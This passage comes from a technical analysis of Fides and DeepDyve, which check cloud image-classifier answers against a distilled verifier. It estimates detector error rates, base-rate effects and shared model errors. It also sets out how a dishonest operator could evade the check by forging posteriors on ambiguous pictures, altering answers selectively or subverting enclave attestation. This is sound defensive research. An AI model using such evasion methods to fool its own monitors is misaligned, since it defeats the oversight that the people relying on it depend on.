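The calculation assumes that each test had equal numbers of attacked and untampered answers, and that the F1-score is for the "no attack" class. Kumar and colleagues state neither outright, but their description of the test set fits the first assumption, and their training formulas, which use 1 for "no attack", fit the second. The calculated false alarm rates also fit. For the ResNet pair on CIFAR-100, they are 6.1%, 6.2%, 6.2% and 6.3% for the four attacks. They should be nearly equal, because every test uses the same untampered answers. If the F1-score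 were for attacks instead, the calculated rate would vary with the attack.

The next table gives the estimates for edited posteriors. It leaves out the EfficientNet pair on ImageNet because, under these assumptions, its accuracy and F1-score for direct edits imply that the detector accepted more than 100% of untampered answers. At least one of the two numbers is therefore probably wrong or out of date.

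| Images | False alarm rate | Direct edits detected | Plausible edits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3–10% | 99% or more | nearly all |
| CIFAR-100 | 5–6% | 86–90% | 71–82% |
| ImageNet (ResNet, DenseNet) | 35–42% | 97–98% | 92–97% |

The detector fails in different ways on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it misses up to 29% of plausible edits. On ImageNet, it catches most edits but also rejects more than a third of good answers. The other version of the paper implies a false alarm rate of 22% to 30%, so we can conclude only that the rate is between a fifth and two-fifths. Even at the lower figure, a client would reject at least one good answer in five, which would make Fides hard to use on ImageNet.

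These estimates may also explain the high summary figures. If Kumar and colleagues combined all four attacks with a single set of untampered answers, four-fifths of the cases would be attacks, and a detector that always raised an alarm would score 80%. With the estimated rates for the ResNet pair on ImageNet, accuracy in such a combined test would be about 88%, which fits their reported figure of above 87%. This is only a guess, because they don't describe how they calculated the summary figures.

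The evaluation also lacks a simple point of comparison, a detector that raises an alarm whenever the two labels differ. Let d be the share of pictures on which the models honestly disagree, and k the share of those on which they still disagree after the attack. If every attack changes the service model's label, such a detector accepts 1 − d of the untampered answers and catches (1 − d) + dk of the attacks. In a balanced test its accuracy is

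1 − d + dk/2

For the EfficientNet pair on CIFAR-10, the rate of honest disagreement, d, can't exceed 6.4%, so comparing labels would be at least 93.6% accurate. Fides was 97.9% accurate on direct edits, an improvement of at most about four percentage points. The learned rule could help much more on CIFAR-100, where honest disagreement is more common. If the models disagreed on 24% of pictures, as DeepDyve's did, and k were one half, comparing labels would be 82% accurate, against 90% to 92% for Fides. The benefit depends on the actual rate of honest disagreement, which is unreported.

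*DiFR*, a later paper that checks a language model's output against a trusted run of the same model, reports a more informative measure called the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold or on the share of attacks in the test. DiFR detected a model compressed to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, using at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output. Fides has a harder task because its verifier is a different model, but reporting an AUC for each attack and the detection rate at a few fixed false alarm rates would allow a fairer judgment of its detector.

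### Repair results

Fides trains its re-classification network alongside the generator and the detector. The network's input is a forged posterior, the verifier's posterior and the cross-entropy between them, and its loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for choosing among the five cases. It learns only from the generator's forgeries, so it is not trained to recognize any kind of attack that the generator doesn't produce.

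The 80% average accuracy mentioned earlier and the best result, 94% for the EfficientNet pair on CIFAR-10, cover only attacks that the detector caught. If a detector caught 80% of attacks and the repair network was right about 80% of those, the client would learn the right case for only 64% of all attacks. Kumar and colleagues say the repair network is more accurate when it runs on every attack, including the missed ones, but don't give those results. A client wouldn't run it on a missed attack anyway, since there would be no alarm.

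An accuracy of 80% is also less impressive than it sounds, because "both right" is so common. On CIFAR-10, both EfficientNet models are right on at least 93.6% of pictures, so a program that always chose "both right" would come close to the reported 94% without looking at the posteriors. Across all nine combinations of dataset and network, the published accuracies imply that this program's average accuracy would be between 65% and 82%. Those limits apply to all pictures. The share could differ among detected attacks, and may well be higher, since attacks are usually easiest to detect when both models were right.

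A better test would measure how often the client ends up with the correct label. A client could skip the repair network and use the verifier's label after every alarm. If attacks and alarms were spread evenly across pictures, that label would be correct at the verifier's usual rate, which for EfficientNet is 97% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on ImageNet. The repair network can improve on this only by flagging cases where the verifier is probably wrong. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often it does so correctly.

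## What does an alarm mean when tampering is rare?

The probability that an alarm is real depends on both the detector's error rates and how often the operator alters answers.

### Most alarms can be false

A hypothetical detector catches 91% of altered answers and raises a false alarm on 9% of honest ones. Comparing labels would give these rates if the cloud model and the verifier disagreed on 9% of pictures without any tampering, and if the operator always switched to the verifier's label when altering answers for those pictures.

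If the operator alters 100 of every 100,000 answers, 91 of the altered answers raise an alarm. The 99,900 unaltered answers raise 8,991 alarms, so only about 1% of all alarms come from altered answers.

| Share of answers altered | Real alarms per 100,000 answers | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 8,999 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 8,991 | 1.0% |
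| 1 in 100 | 910 | 8,910 | 9.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,100 | 8,100 | 53% |

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

For this detector the ratio is 0.91/0.09, or about 10, so an alarm multiplies the odds of tampering by about ten. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 99. The absence of an alarm divides the odds by about ten.

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector when tampering is rare. If the operator alters 1 answer in 1,000, this detector is right 91% of the time, while one that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

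Network intrusion detection has the same problem. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returns to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that a useful detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher thinks the field still has no clear idea how low that rate must be. If 1 answer in 1,000 is altered, the invented detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 9% to 0.09% for half its alarms to be real.

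Fides is far from that level. The most favourable estimates for CIFAR-10 in the previous section were a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 3%. At those rates, about 1 alarm in 31 would be real. At 97% and 35%, which are typical of direct edits on ImageNet, about 1 in 360 would be real. These figures assume that 1 answer in 1,000 is false, but a client doesn't know the true share, and a dishonest operator can change it at any time.

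### A limit no detector can beat

The more the scores of honest and altered answers overlap, the less a better detector can help. A score here is whatever the detector uses, such as the Jeffreys divergence or the full pair of posteriors.

Let P be the distribution of scores for honest answers and Q the distribution for altered ones. A detector raises an alarm for some set of scores, A. Its false alarm rate is P(A), its detection rate is Q(A), and the share of altered answers it misses is 1 − Q(A). Adding the two kinds of error gives

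misses + false alarms = 1 − (Q(A) − P(A))

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed it, so

misses + false alarms ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

Total variation here measures the distance between two collections of scores from many pictures, not between two posteriors for one picture as it did earlier. The detector has to treat equal scores equally, so when honest and altered answers have the same score, it must get one group or the other wrong. The invented detector's two error rates add up to 18%, which is possible only if the total variation is at least 0.82.

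Suppose the scores fall into three bands.

| Score | Honest answers | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 5% |
| Middle | 10% | 15% |
| High | 5% | 80% |

The total variation is ½(0.80 + 0.05 + 0.75) = 0.80, so the false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 20%. Raising an alarm for middle and high scores reaches this limit, with 15% false alarms and 5% misses. Raising an alarm only for high scores gives 5% false alarms and 20% misses, or 25% in total. This second rule is still better when tampering is rare. If 1 answer in 1,000 is altered, 1.6% of its alarms are real, compared with 0.6% for the first rule.

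A larger detector network or a more careful threshold can bring the errors down to the limit but not below it. The provider can lower the limit only by making the scores overlap less, for example with a verifier that imitates the service model more closely. Reducing the two posteriors to one number cannot shrink the overlap and may increase it. Kumar and colleagues found that the overlap grew with the complexity of the dataset and the number of classes, which fits Fides's weaker results on ImageNet.

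### Pooling helps against repeated tampering

A client who can't trust a single alarm can still count alarms over many queries. If the operator alters 5% of answers, the invented detector's alarm rate rises from 9% to

0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 91% = 13.1%

To notice the rise, the client needs enough queries for it to stand out from chance. Let p₀ be the normal alarm rate and p₁ the raised one. The usual approximation for the number of queries is

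n = [(2.33 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constant 2.33 keeps the chance of wrongly accusing an honest server at 1%, and 1.28 gives a 90% chance of catching a dishonest one. If the alarm rate is 9% for an honest server and 13.1% for a dishonest one, n is about 720 queries. The honest server would cause about 65 alarms and the dishonest one about 94, and the client would become suspicious at 83.

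| Share of answers altered | Alarm rate | Queries needed | Answers altered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.2% | 200 | 20 |
| 5% | 13.1% | 720 | 36 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 16,300 | 163 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.6 million | 1,600 |

The number of queries a client needs to notice tampering grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of answers altered. If an operator alters answers a tenth as often, the client needs about 100 times as many queries, so the operator can alter about ten times as many answers before the client notices. A lower false alarm rate greatly reduces the number of queries needed, even if the detector then misses more attacks. With 1% false alarms and 80% detection, a client would notice tampering with 5% of answers after a little over 200 queries.

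The formula assumes that errors on different queries are independent, but a car may send ten video frames of the same sign, and if the verifier misreads one it will probably misread the others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured this effect in a different setting, an automatic checker for mathematics answers from a small language model. The model answered each question eight times, and the checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. The number of independent observations in a group of k with correlation ρ is

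k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

so eight answers carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. With the same correlation, a car sending ten frames per sign would need about 4,100 frames, not 720.

Pooling does not help detect a single targeted alteration. Suppose the operator answers 719 queries honestly and changes one answer, about the stop sign at a particular junction. That adds 0.82 to the expected number of alarms, while chance typically moves the count up or down by about eight. The false answer probably raises an alarm, but that alarm is one of about 65 that look the same. Combining reports from many cars makes this worse, because it adds more honest answers.

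A change in the inputs can also look exactly like an attack. Suppose the false alarm rate is 9% in daylight and 50% at night, and the car starts to take a tenth of its pictures at night. The overall alarm rate becomes

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 50% = 13.1%

This is the same rate as when the operator alters 5% of answers, and more queries won't distinguish nightfall from tampering. The client could count daytime and night-time alarms separately, or compare several servers that receive similar pictures. Nightfall should raise the alarm rate on all of them, whereas a dishonest operator raises it on one.

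### Disagreement as a sign of honest mistakes

Alarms are more common at night because classifiers make more mistakes then. An alarm raised when there was no tampering may therefore still be useful as a sign that the service model is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the pictures. Two classifiers that each have an error rate of ε could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2ε of new pictures. In practice, the disagreement rate was close to ε. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number pictures, the error rate was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A developer can therefore estimate accuracy on new pictures without labelling them.

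Jiang and colleagues explain this by *calibration*, which means that predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are right. Suppose that, for pictures of a certain kind, 80% of training runs produce a model that answers "stop" and 20% produce one that answers "yield". Two randomly chosen models disagree with probability

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

If the runs are calibrated as a group, 80% of these pictures really show stop signs and 20% show yield signs. A randomly chosen model is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

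The match also held roughly for some changes in the inputs, such as between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, though not for all of them. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, tried to reproduce the results and found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises. When this happens, the estimate is least reliable at high disagreement, which is when a client most needs it. Checking the calibration on new data requires labels.

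A verifier is smaller than the service model, not a second training run of it, and adds mistakes of its own, so the disagreement rate should overstate the service model's error rate. DeepDyve's results fit this. Across its four datasets, disagreement rises with the service model's error rate, but on the two easiest, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the models disagree about twice as often as the service model is wrong. At least half of those disagreements must therefore be on pictures the service model classified correctly.

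The results above concern rates over many inputs. For single answers, Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how probable one language model's answer was according to a second model. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer was less probable by this measure than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. Using the first model's own uncertainty instead gave 59%. In these tests, the second model was always at least as accurate as the first. On one set of general-knowledge questions, where the two were almost equally accurate, the figure fell to 42%, worse than chance. This is discouraging for a verifier that is usually weaker than the model it checks.

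### Mistakes that models share

Disagreement can't expose a mistake that both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens when two models judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share that both accept is

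p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and a second accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false claims are accepted by both, and the second model catches 90% of the first's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% are accepted by both, and the second model catches only about half of the first's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open language models on five sets of claims. They read each model's verdict from its text output and, using a simple classifier, from its internal activity. When they used the classifiers, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better classifier's mistakes on average. Disagreement should expose somewhat more mistakes in an image classifier with many classes, because two models can both be wrong and still give different labels.

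Choosing models from different families hardly helped, and it mattered less than how accurate the models were. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose slightly.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

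(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

More capable models had higher values, even though the comparison used only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also finds that models are more similar when they share a developer or a basic design. A Fides verifier shares both with its service model.

That paper also tested using one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A small verifier is normally weaker than the cloud model it checks, so it would tend to reject correct answers.

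The extreme case is a model that checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

### What distillation passes on

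Distillation moves a verifier towards this extreme, and the training loss shows why. At a temperature of 1, the weighted sum of two cross-entropies that DeepDyve uses is the same as a single cross-entropy with a mixed target:

λp + (1 − λ)y

The verifier learns to match the target (1 − λ)y + λp, where y gives the true class a probability of 1, p is the service model's posterior, and λ is the weight on imitation. Suppose the service model misreads a stop sign and outputs (0.07, 0.90, 0.03) for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit". With λ = 0.5, the target is (0.535, 0.45, 0.015), and the verifier still learns to answer "stop". Above a λ of about 0.55, "yield" has the highest target probability, and the verifier learns the mistake. With λ = 0.9, for example, the target is (0.163, 0.81, 0.027).

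How much this matters depends on how often the service model is wrong or unsure about its training pictures. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, using students the same size as their teachers. Teachers that got 99.98% of their training pictures right passed on almost none of their mistakes, because their posteriors nearly matched the true labels. Other teachers trained on randomly distorted pictures and got only 84% of them right, though they did better on new pictures. Their students agreed with the teacher's wrong answers about 12 percentage points more often than the best control model did, a much larger increase than for right answers.

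In particle physics, Agarwal and colleagues found that in all 30 of their teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the same student trained alone. The distilled student also made fewer false positives overall, so a distilled verifier can be more accurate than one trained alone but worse at exposing the service model's errors.

The form of the loss also affects whether a student copies its teacher's rare errors. In *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher was a language model that made a planted error in 2.25% of its outputs. Students trained to minimise KL(p‖q), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's, made the error in about 1.5% of theirs. Students trained to minimise KL(q‖p) never made it in 6,400 samples. The cross-entropy loss in DeepDyve and Fides corresponds to KL(p‖q).

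An invented example shows the trade-off. The service model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 pictures, and nobody tampers with anything.

| Verifier | Disagrees when service model is wrong | Disagrees when service model is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 80 of 100 | 70 of 900 | 150 |
| Distilled | 40 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 90 |

Distillation cuts the false alarm rate for tampering from 15% to 9%, mostly because the verifier stops flagging the service model's own mistakes. The same training doesn't work well for detecting both tampering and mistakes, so a provider that wants to catch both needs a second, separately trained verifier.

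### Responses to an alarm

A response makes sense if it prevents more expected harm than it causes. When 1% of alarms are real, a false answer has to do more than 100 times as much harm as the response. A second query may easily meet that condition, but braking hard in traffic probably doesn't.

The next table continues the example with the distilled verifier, which gives the right label on 30 of the 90 pictures where the models disagree. The client responds to every disagreement, and the server is honest.

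| Response | Right | Wrong | No answer | Extra runs of the service model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold the answer | 850 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Use the verifier's answer | 880 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Recompute on a trusted machine | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Ask a second server | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Withholding answers that raise an alarm increases accuracy on the rest from 90% to 93.4%, because the service model is wrong more often than usual when the two models disagree. Gorbett and Jana suggest using disagreement this way for language models, and also sending doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model. Withholding answers suits a medical service that can refer patients to a doctor better than it suits a moving car. It also lets a dishonest operator easily deny service by causing alarms on purpose.

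A client that uses the verifier's answer after every disagreement always ends up with the verifier's label, since the two labels are the same whenever the models agree. It therefore gains nothing from the large model. In the example, following the verifier is still better than ignoring the alarm once the operator alters more than about 2.3% of answers. This is because an altered answer that raises an alarm falls on a picture where the models had agreed, and the verifier is right on 93% of those pictures. A detector that lets some disagreements pass, as in Fides, would keep more of the large model's correct answers.

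Recomputing an answer on a trusted machine gives the service model's true answer whether or not the alarm was real. This requires the model's weights and hardware that can run the model, which a client who rents the service usually lacks. The provider could offer to recompute disputed answers, but this would delay them.

Asking a second server needs no such access. If both servers are supposed to run the same model, their untampered answers to the same picture should match apart from tiny rounding differences, so nearly all false alarms disappear. A mismatch shows that at least one server is at fault, and the verifier's label or a third server can help decide which. The method fails if the same attacker controls both servers, or if the provider's model already contained the backdoor. Using a second server also reveals the picture to another operator.

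A second server also makes repeated tampering much easier to prove. With the invented detector and 5% of answers altered, the client would find a confirmed mismatch after about 22 queries on average, while noticing a rise in the alarm rate would take 720. With 1 in 1,000 altered, it would take about 1,100 queries instead of 1.6 million. The client contacts the second server only after an alarm, so that server processes only about one query in eleven.

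## What can an attacker who knows about the verifier do?

As noted earlier, Kumar and colleagues assume an operator who knows both the service model and the defence but can't get into the enclave.

The provider gives the detector to every client, and a server may be another customer's laptop, so a server's operator can download the detector and test forged posteriors on it in private. The verifier is better protected because the operator has only an encrypted copy. However, every client receives the verifier's posterior with each answer, so an operator who is also a client can learn how the verifier behaves. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

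The paper tests its detector against weaker attacks than its assumptions allow. The plausible edits include forgeries adjusted using a verifier the attacker built, but apparently none that the attacker optimised against the trained detector. The formal problem is also easier than the client's real task. It involves picking the honest answer from an honest and a forged one for the same picture, whereas a client receives only one answer and has to judge whether it is honest.

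### What each part of the defence depends on

| Part of Fides | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's weights | The enclave keeps the operator out | The operator can make the verifier agree with anything |
| Verifier's posterior | The client's connection ends in the genuine enclave | The operator can supply both posteriors |
| Verifier's input | Nobody altered the picture before it reached the enclave | Both models may make the same mistake |
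| Detector | It runs on the client's own device | The operator can choose the verdict |
| Training | The provider and the public starting weights are trustworthy | Both models may contain the same backdoor |

The first two assumptions depend on the enclave hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks published in 2025 let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves and forge Intel attestations, and that both makers consider such attacks out of scope. Excluding them is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but in Fides the attacker may own the machine.

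*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, and the client compares this with the identifier in the attestation. The check takes about five milliseconds. It would help a client who trusts a cloud company's physical security but fears intruders on its network. It wouldn't protect against an operator with physical access to the certified machine. According to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a dishonest technician might need only one short visit, even in a data centre.

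The connection to the enclave may also be weaker than Fides assumes. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research showing that a client on the kind of attested connection Fides uses could verify a genuine enclave and still send its data to a different machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In Fides, the other machine could return a verifier posterior that matches any forgery. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents a newer design that ties the attestation to each individual connection.

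A provider would also have to plan for different hardware. Intel will drop SGX, the type of enclave Fides was built on, after its upcoming Diamond Rapids server chips, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware).

### Attacks on the server

If the enclave is secure, the operator can influence the client's verdict only through the posterior it returns for the service model. If it alters its own copy of the picture or plants a backdoor, it gets whatever posterior the service model produces, while the verifier still runs on the clean picture. But it can return any posterior by editing the output directly. Edited outputs are therefore the worst case, and a detector that caught even the least detectable edits would also catch every other attack on the server.

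The edits in Fides's tests were probably not the hardest to detect. For the ResNet pair on CIFAR-10, the detector did worse on adversarial inputs than on plausible edits. This may be only because some of the adversarial changes didn't work. If not, some false posteriors are harder to detect than the handwritten ones.

### Pictures altered before they reach the client

If an attacker alters the road sign, or the picture before the client sends it, both models receive the same altered input. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, which researchers call *transferability*. A Fides verifier seems especially vulnerable to transferred examples because it comes from the same family as the service model and was trained on its outputs.

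Kumar and colleagues base their method on the idea that the two models' *decision boundaries*, where a small change in the input changes the label, largely overlap. This overlap keeps disagreement low when the server is honest, but it also means that altering a picture to cross one model's boundary may push it across the other's. They cite evidence that distilled models resist adversarial examples better than their teachers do, which would help, but they don't measure how often one altered picture fools both of their models. In their threat model, all attacks happen on the server.

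A provider therefore faces a trade-off, because a verifier that imitates the service model more closely is better at detecting a dishonest server but probably worse at detecting an altered road sign.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered picture is closely linked to classifying it correctly, although detection may seem easier.

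In his proof, a detector is a whole system that takes a picture and either returns a label or rejects it. The system is robust at distance ε for a picture if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. The distance can be any metric, such as the largest change to any one pixel.

From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

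1. Run the detector on the picture received. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of the one received until the detector accepts one.
3. Use the label of the accepted picture. If there is none, guess.

Let x be the original picture and x̂ the altered one, at most ε/2 away. The search can't fail, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture x′ that the search finds satisfies

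d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepted x′, which is within ε of the original, so the label for x′ must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search would take far too long for this to be a practical classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim to detect changes of size ε should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly despite changes of size ε/2. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an equally inefficient detector robust at ε.

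Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy, while the best real classifier reached 30% against changes of the same size. The results for feature squeezing, also among the 12, implied 67% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier. Some of these detectors might have been real breakthroughs, but most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to defeat the detector. Stronger attacks later broke many of them.

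The theorem applies to Fides when both models receive the same altered picture. The service model, the verifier and the client's detector then form one system that either accepts a label or rejects the picture. A provider who claims that this system reliably catches altered pictures is also claiming a major advance in robust classification.

The theorem doesn't cover an operator who alters only the server's copy of the picture, because the verifier still has the original. It also doesn't cover an operator who edits the output and leaves the picture unchanged. Stickers are another exception because, as Tramèr notes, the usual measure of a patch's size isn't a metric, so the inequality in the proof can fail.

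### Edited answers on ambiguous pictures

An edited posterior is hardest to detect when it is close to what the verifier would output. How close it can be depends on how sure the verifier is. Let q₁ be the probability the verifier gives to the right class and q₂ the probability it gives to the runner-up. To change the label, the operator has to return a posterior in which the runner-up is at least level with the right class. The smallest total variation between such a posterior and the verifier's is

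(q₁ − q₂) / 2

because each unit of probability moved from one class to the other closes the gap by two.

The table shows the closest false posterior for a clear stop sign and an ambiguous one. The verifier's probabilities are for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", in that order. The last column gives the Jeffreys divergence for the same false posterior.

| Verifier's posterior | False label | Smallest total variation | Jeffreys |
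|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | yield | 0.325 | 0.27 |
| (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | speed limit | 0.375 | 0.52 |
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | yield | 0.025 | 0.001 |
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | speed limit | 0.283 | 0.32 |

In the earlier road-sign example, the total variation distance between the honest answer and the verifier's posterior was 0.10. If that is typical, whenever the verifier's top two classes differ by less than 0.20 in probability, some false answer is closer to the verifier's posterior than an ordinary honest one. A detector that relies on this distance cannot catch such an answer without also rejecting many honest ones.

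An attacker is harder to detect when the false label is similar to the true one than when it is very different. On the ambiguous sign, for example, "yield" requires almost no change, while "speed limit" still stands out.

If the verifier ranks a wrong class highest, the operator can return that class with a posterior that matches the verifier's almost exactly, so this attack doesn't require a near-tie.

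An average detection rate can be misleading when the operator chooses which answers to alter. Suppose a detector catches 95% of false answers on clear pictures, which make up 90% of the traffic, and 20% on ambiguous ones. Its average detection rate is 87.5%, but it catches only 20% of false answers if the operator alters only those for ambiguous pictures. If the detector also raises an alarm on 20% of honest answers to ambiguous pictures, the tampering doesn't change the overall alarm rate, so counting alarms over many queries won't reveal it.

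This strategy requires the attacker to wait for suitable pictures, so an operator who wants to change the answer for one clearly visible stop sign can't use it.

### A secret or changing verifier

A provider could make the verifier's outputs harder to learn by running the detector inside the enclave and sending clients only its verdict. An operator posing as a client would then learn much less from each query. But honest clients would no longer receive the verifier's posterior, so they couldn't use Fides's method of repairing an answer after an alarm.

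The provider could also train several verifiers and have the enclave pick one at random after the operator has returned the service model's answer. A forgery adjusted to one verifier might differ noticeably from another's answer. Cui and Pei found that students of the same teacher can differ substantially, which is encouraging, although they didn't study image classifiers. But the verifiers would probably be unsure about many of the same pictures, and a forgery for one of those pictures could be close to all the verifiers' answers.

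Nobody appears to have tested a changing verifier in a system like Fides. Tramèr warns that randomised defences against adversarial examples are very hard to evaluate, so a provider would need to test a changing verifier against attackers who know about the random choice.

### Several verifiers of different design

Running several verifiers on every picture would help most if their errors were independent. The invented detector from the previous section catches 91% of altered answers and raises a false alarm on 9% of honest ones. A majority vote among three independent detectors like it would catch 97.7% of altered answers and raise a false alarm on 2.3% of honest ones. An alarm would then multiply the odds of tampering by about 43 instead of 10. If all three always made the same errors, the vote would be no more accurate than a single detector.

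The service model and the verifier might make less similar errors if their designs differed more. Kumar and colleagues used verifiers from the same family as the service model but note that other designs are possible. A verifier from another family might resist an adversarial picture that fools the service model, though it would probably also disagree more often when nothing is wrong. With language models, choosing different families hardly reduced the mistakes they shared, but those were ordinary mistakes, and the result for adversarial pictures could be different.

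### Random full recomputation

The most dependable reply to edited answers is to run the service model again on a trusted machine for a random share of queries. As with a second server, the outputs should match, so even a near-tie on an ambiguous picture would show up. If the client or provider recomputes a share r of queries, the chance of catching at least one of k altered answers is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

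When r is 1%, an operator that alters 230 answers has a 90% chance of being caught. When r is 10%, altering 22 answers carries the same risk. The operator can't improve its odds by choosing ambiguous pictures if it can't predict which queries the client or provider will recompute. A single altered answer goes undetected with probability 1 − r.

A provider could also combine recomputation with a verifier. The verifier's posterior shows which pictures are ambiguous, so the provider could recompute predictions for those more often and rely on the verifier for clear ones. It would still need to check some clear pictures at random, because the verifier is sometimes confidently wrong.

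Recomputation doesn't help when someone altered the picture before it reached the client. The trusted machine would run the same model on the same altered picture and return the same wrong answer.

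## What does the check cost beside proofs, recomputation and sealed hardware?

A check adds computation, which somebody has to pay for, and delay for the client, but more of one doesn't always mean more of the other. A verifier running on spare processor cores uses extra electricity but may not delay the answer at all. DeepDyve's reruns add little computation on average but double the wait for the inputs that need them.

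### Computation and delay

Let S be the time the service model takes for one picture, V the verifier's time and D the detector's. If the two models run one after the other, the client waits

S + V + D

If they run in parallel on separate hardware, it waits

max(S, V) + D

With invented times of 30 milliseconds for S, 12 for V and 0.2 for D, the wait is 42.2 milliseconds if the two models run in sequence and 30.2 if they run in parallel. The amount of computation is the same. When they run in parallel and the verifier is already faster than the service model, making the verifier smaller doesn't shorten the wait. A provider with spare hardware can therefore choose a larger verifier that agrees with the service model more often.

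When DeepDyve reruns the service model, the wait is max(S, V) + S, or 60 milliseconds in the example. On CIFAR-10, it reruns the model for about 8% of inputs, which adds only 2.5 milliseconds to the average wait. DeepDyve's formula measures average computation, so it doesn't show this longer wait. A car that has to react by a deadline needs the full 60 milliseconds available for every input.

Fides needs no reruns. Kumar and colleagues timed its verifier on a server with an Intel Xeon processor, and its detector on a desktop processor, a phone chip and a small ARM chip of the kind found in connected devices. The detector adds negligible delay, under 260 microseconds in the worst case. A version of the detector that takes only the cross-entropy as input is faster. Kumar and colleagues give its time on ImageNet as 0.076% of the full version's, but they probably meant 7.6%, since the lower figure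 would mean running a network with more than 65,000 multiplications in about a fifth of a microsecond.

In the ResNet and EfficientNet pairs, the verifier ran much faster inside the enclave than the service model did outside it on the same processor. The DenseNet verifier took 178 milliseconds longer than its unprotected service model. When the service models ran on a graphics processor (GPU), all the verifiers in the enclave were slower than their service models, by up to 130 milliseconds for DenseNet. Even if the two ran in parallel, the client would wait up to 130 milliseconds longer than without a check. That delay could matter in a car, which travels 1.8 metres in that time at 50 kilometres an hour, although Kumar and colleagues call the difference marginal.

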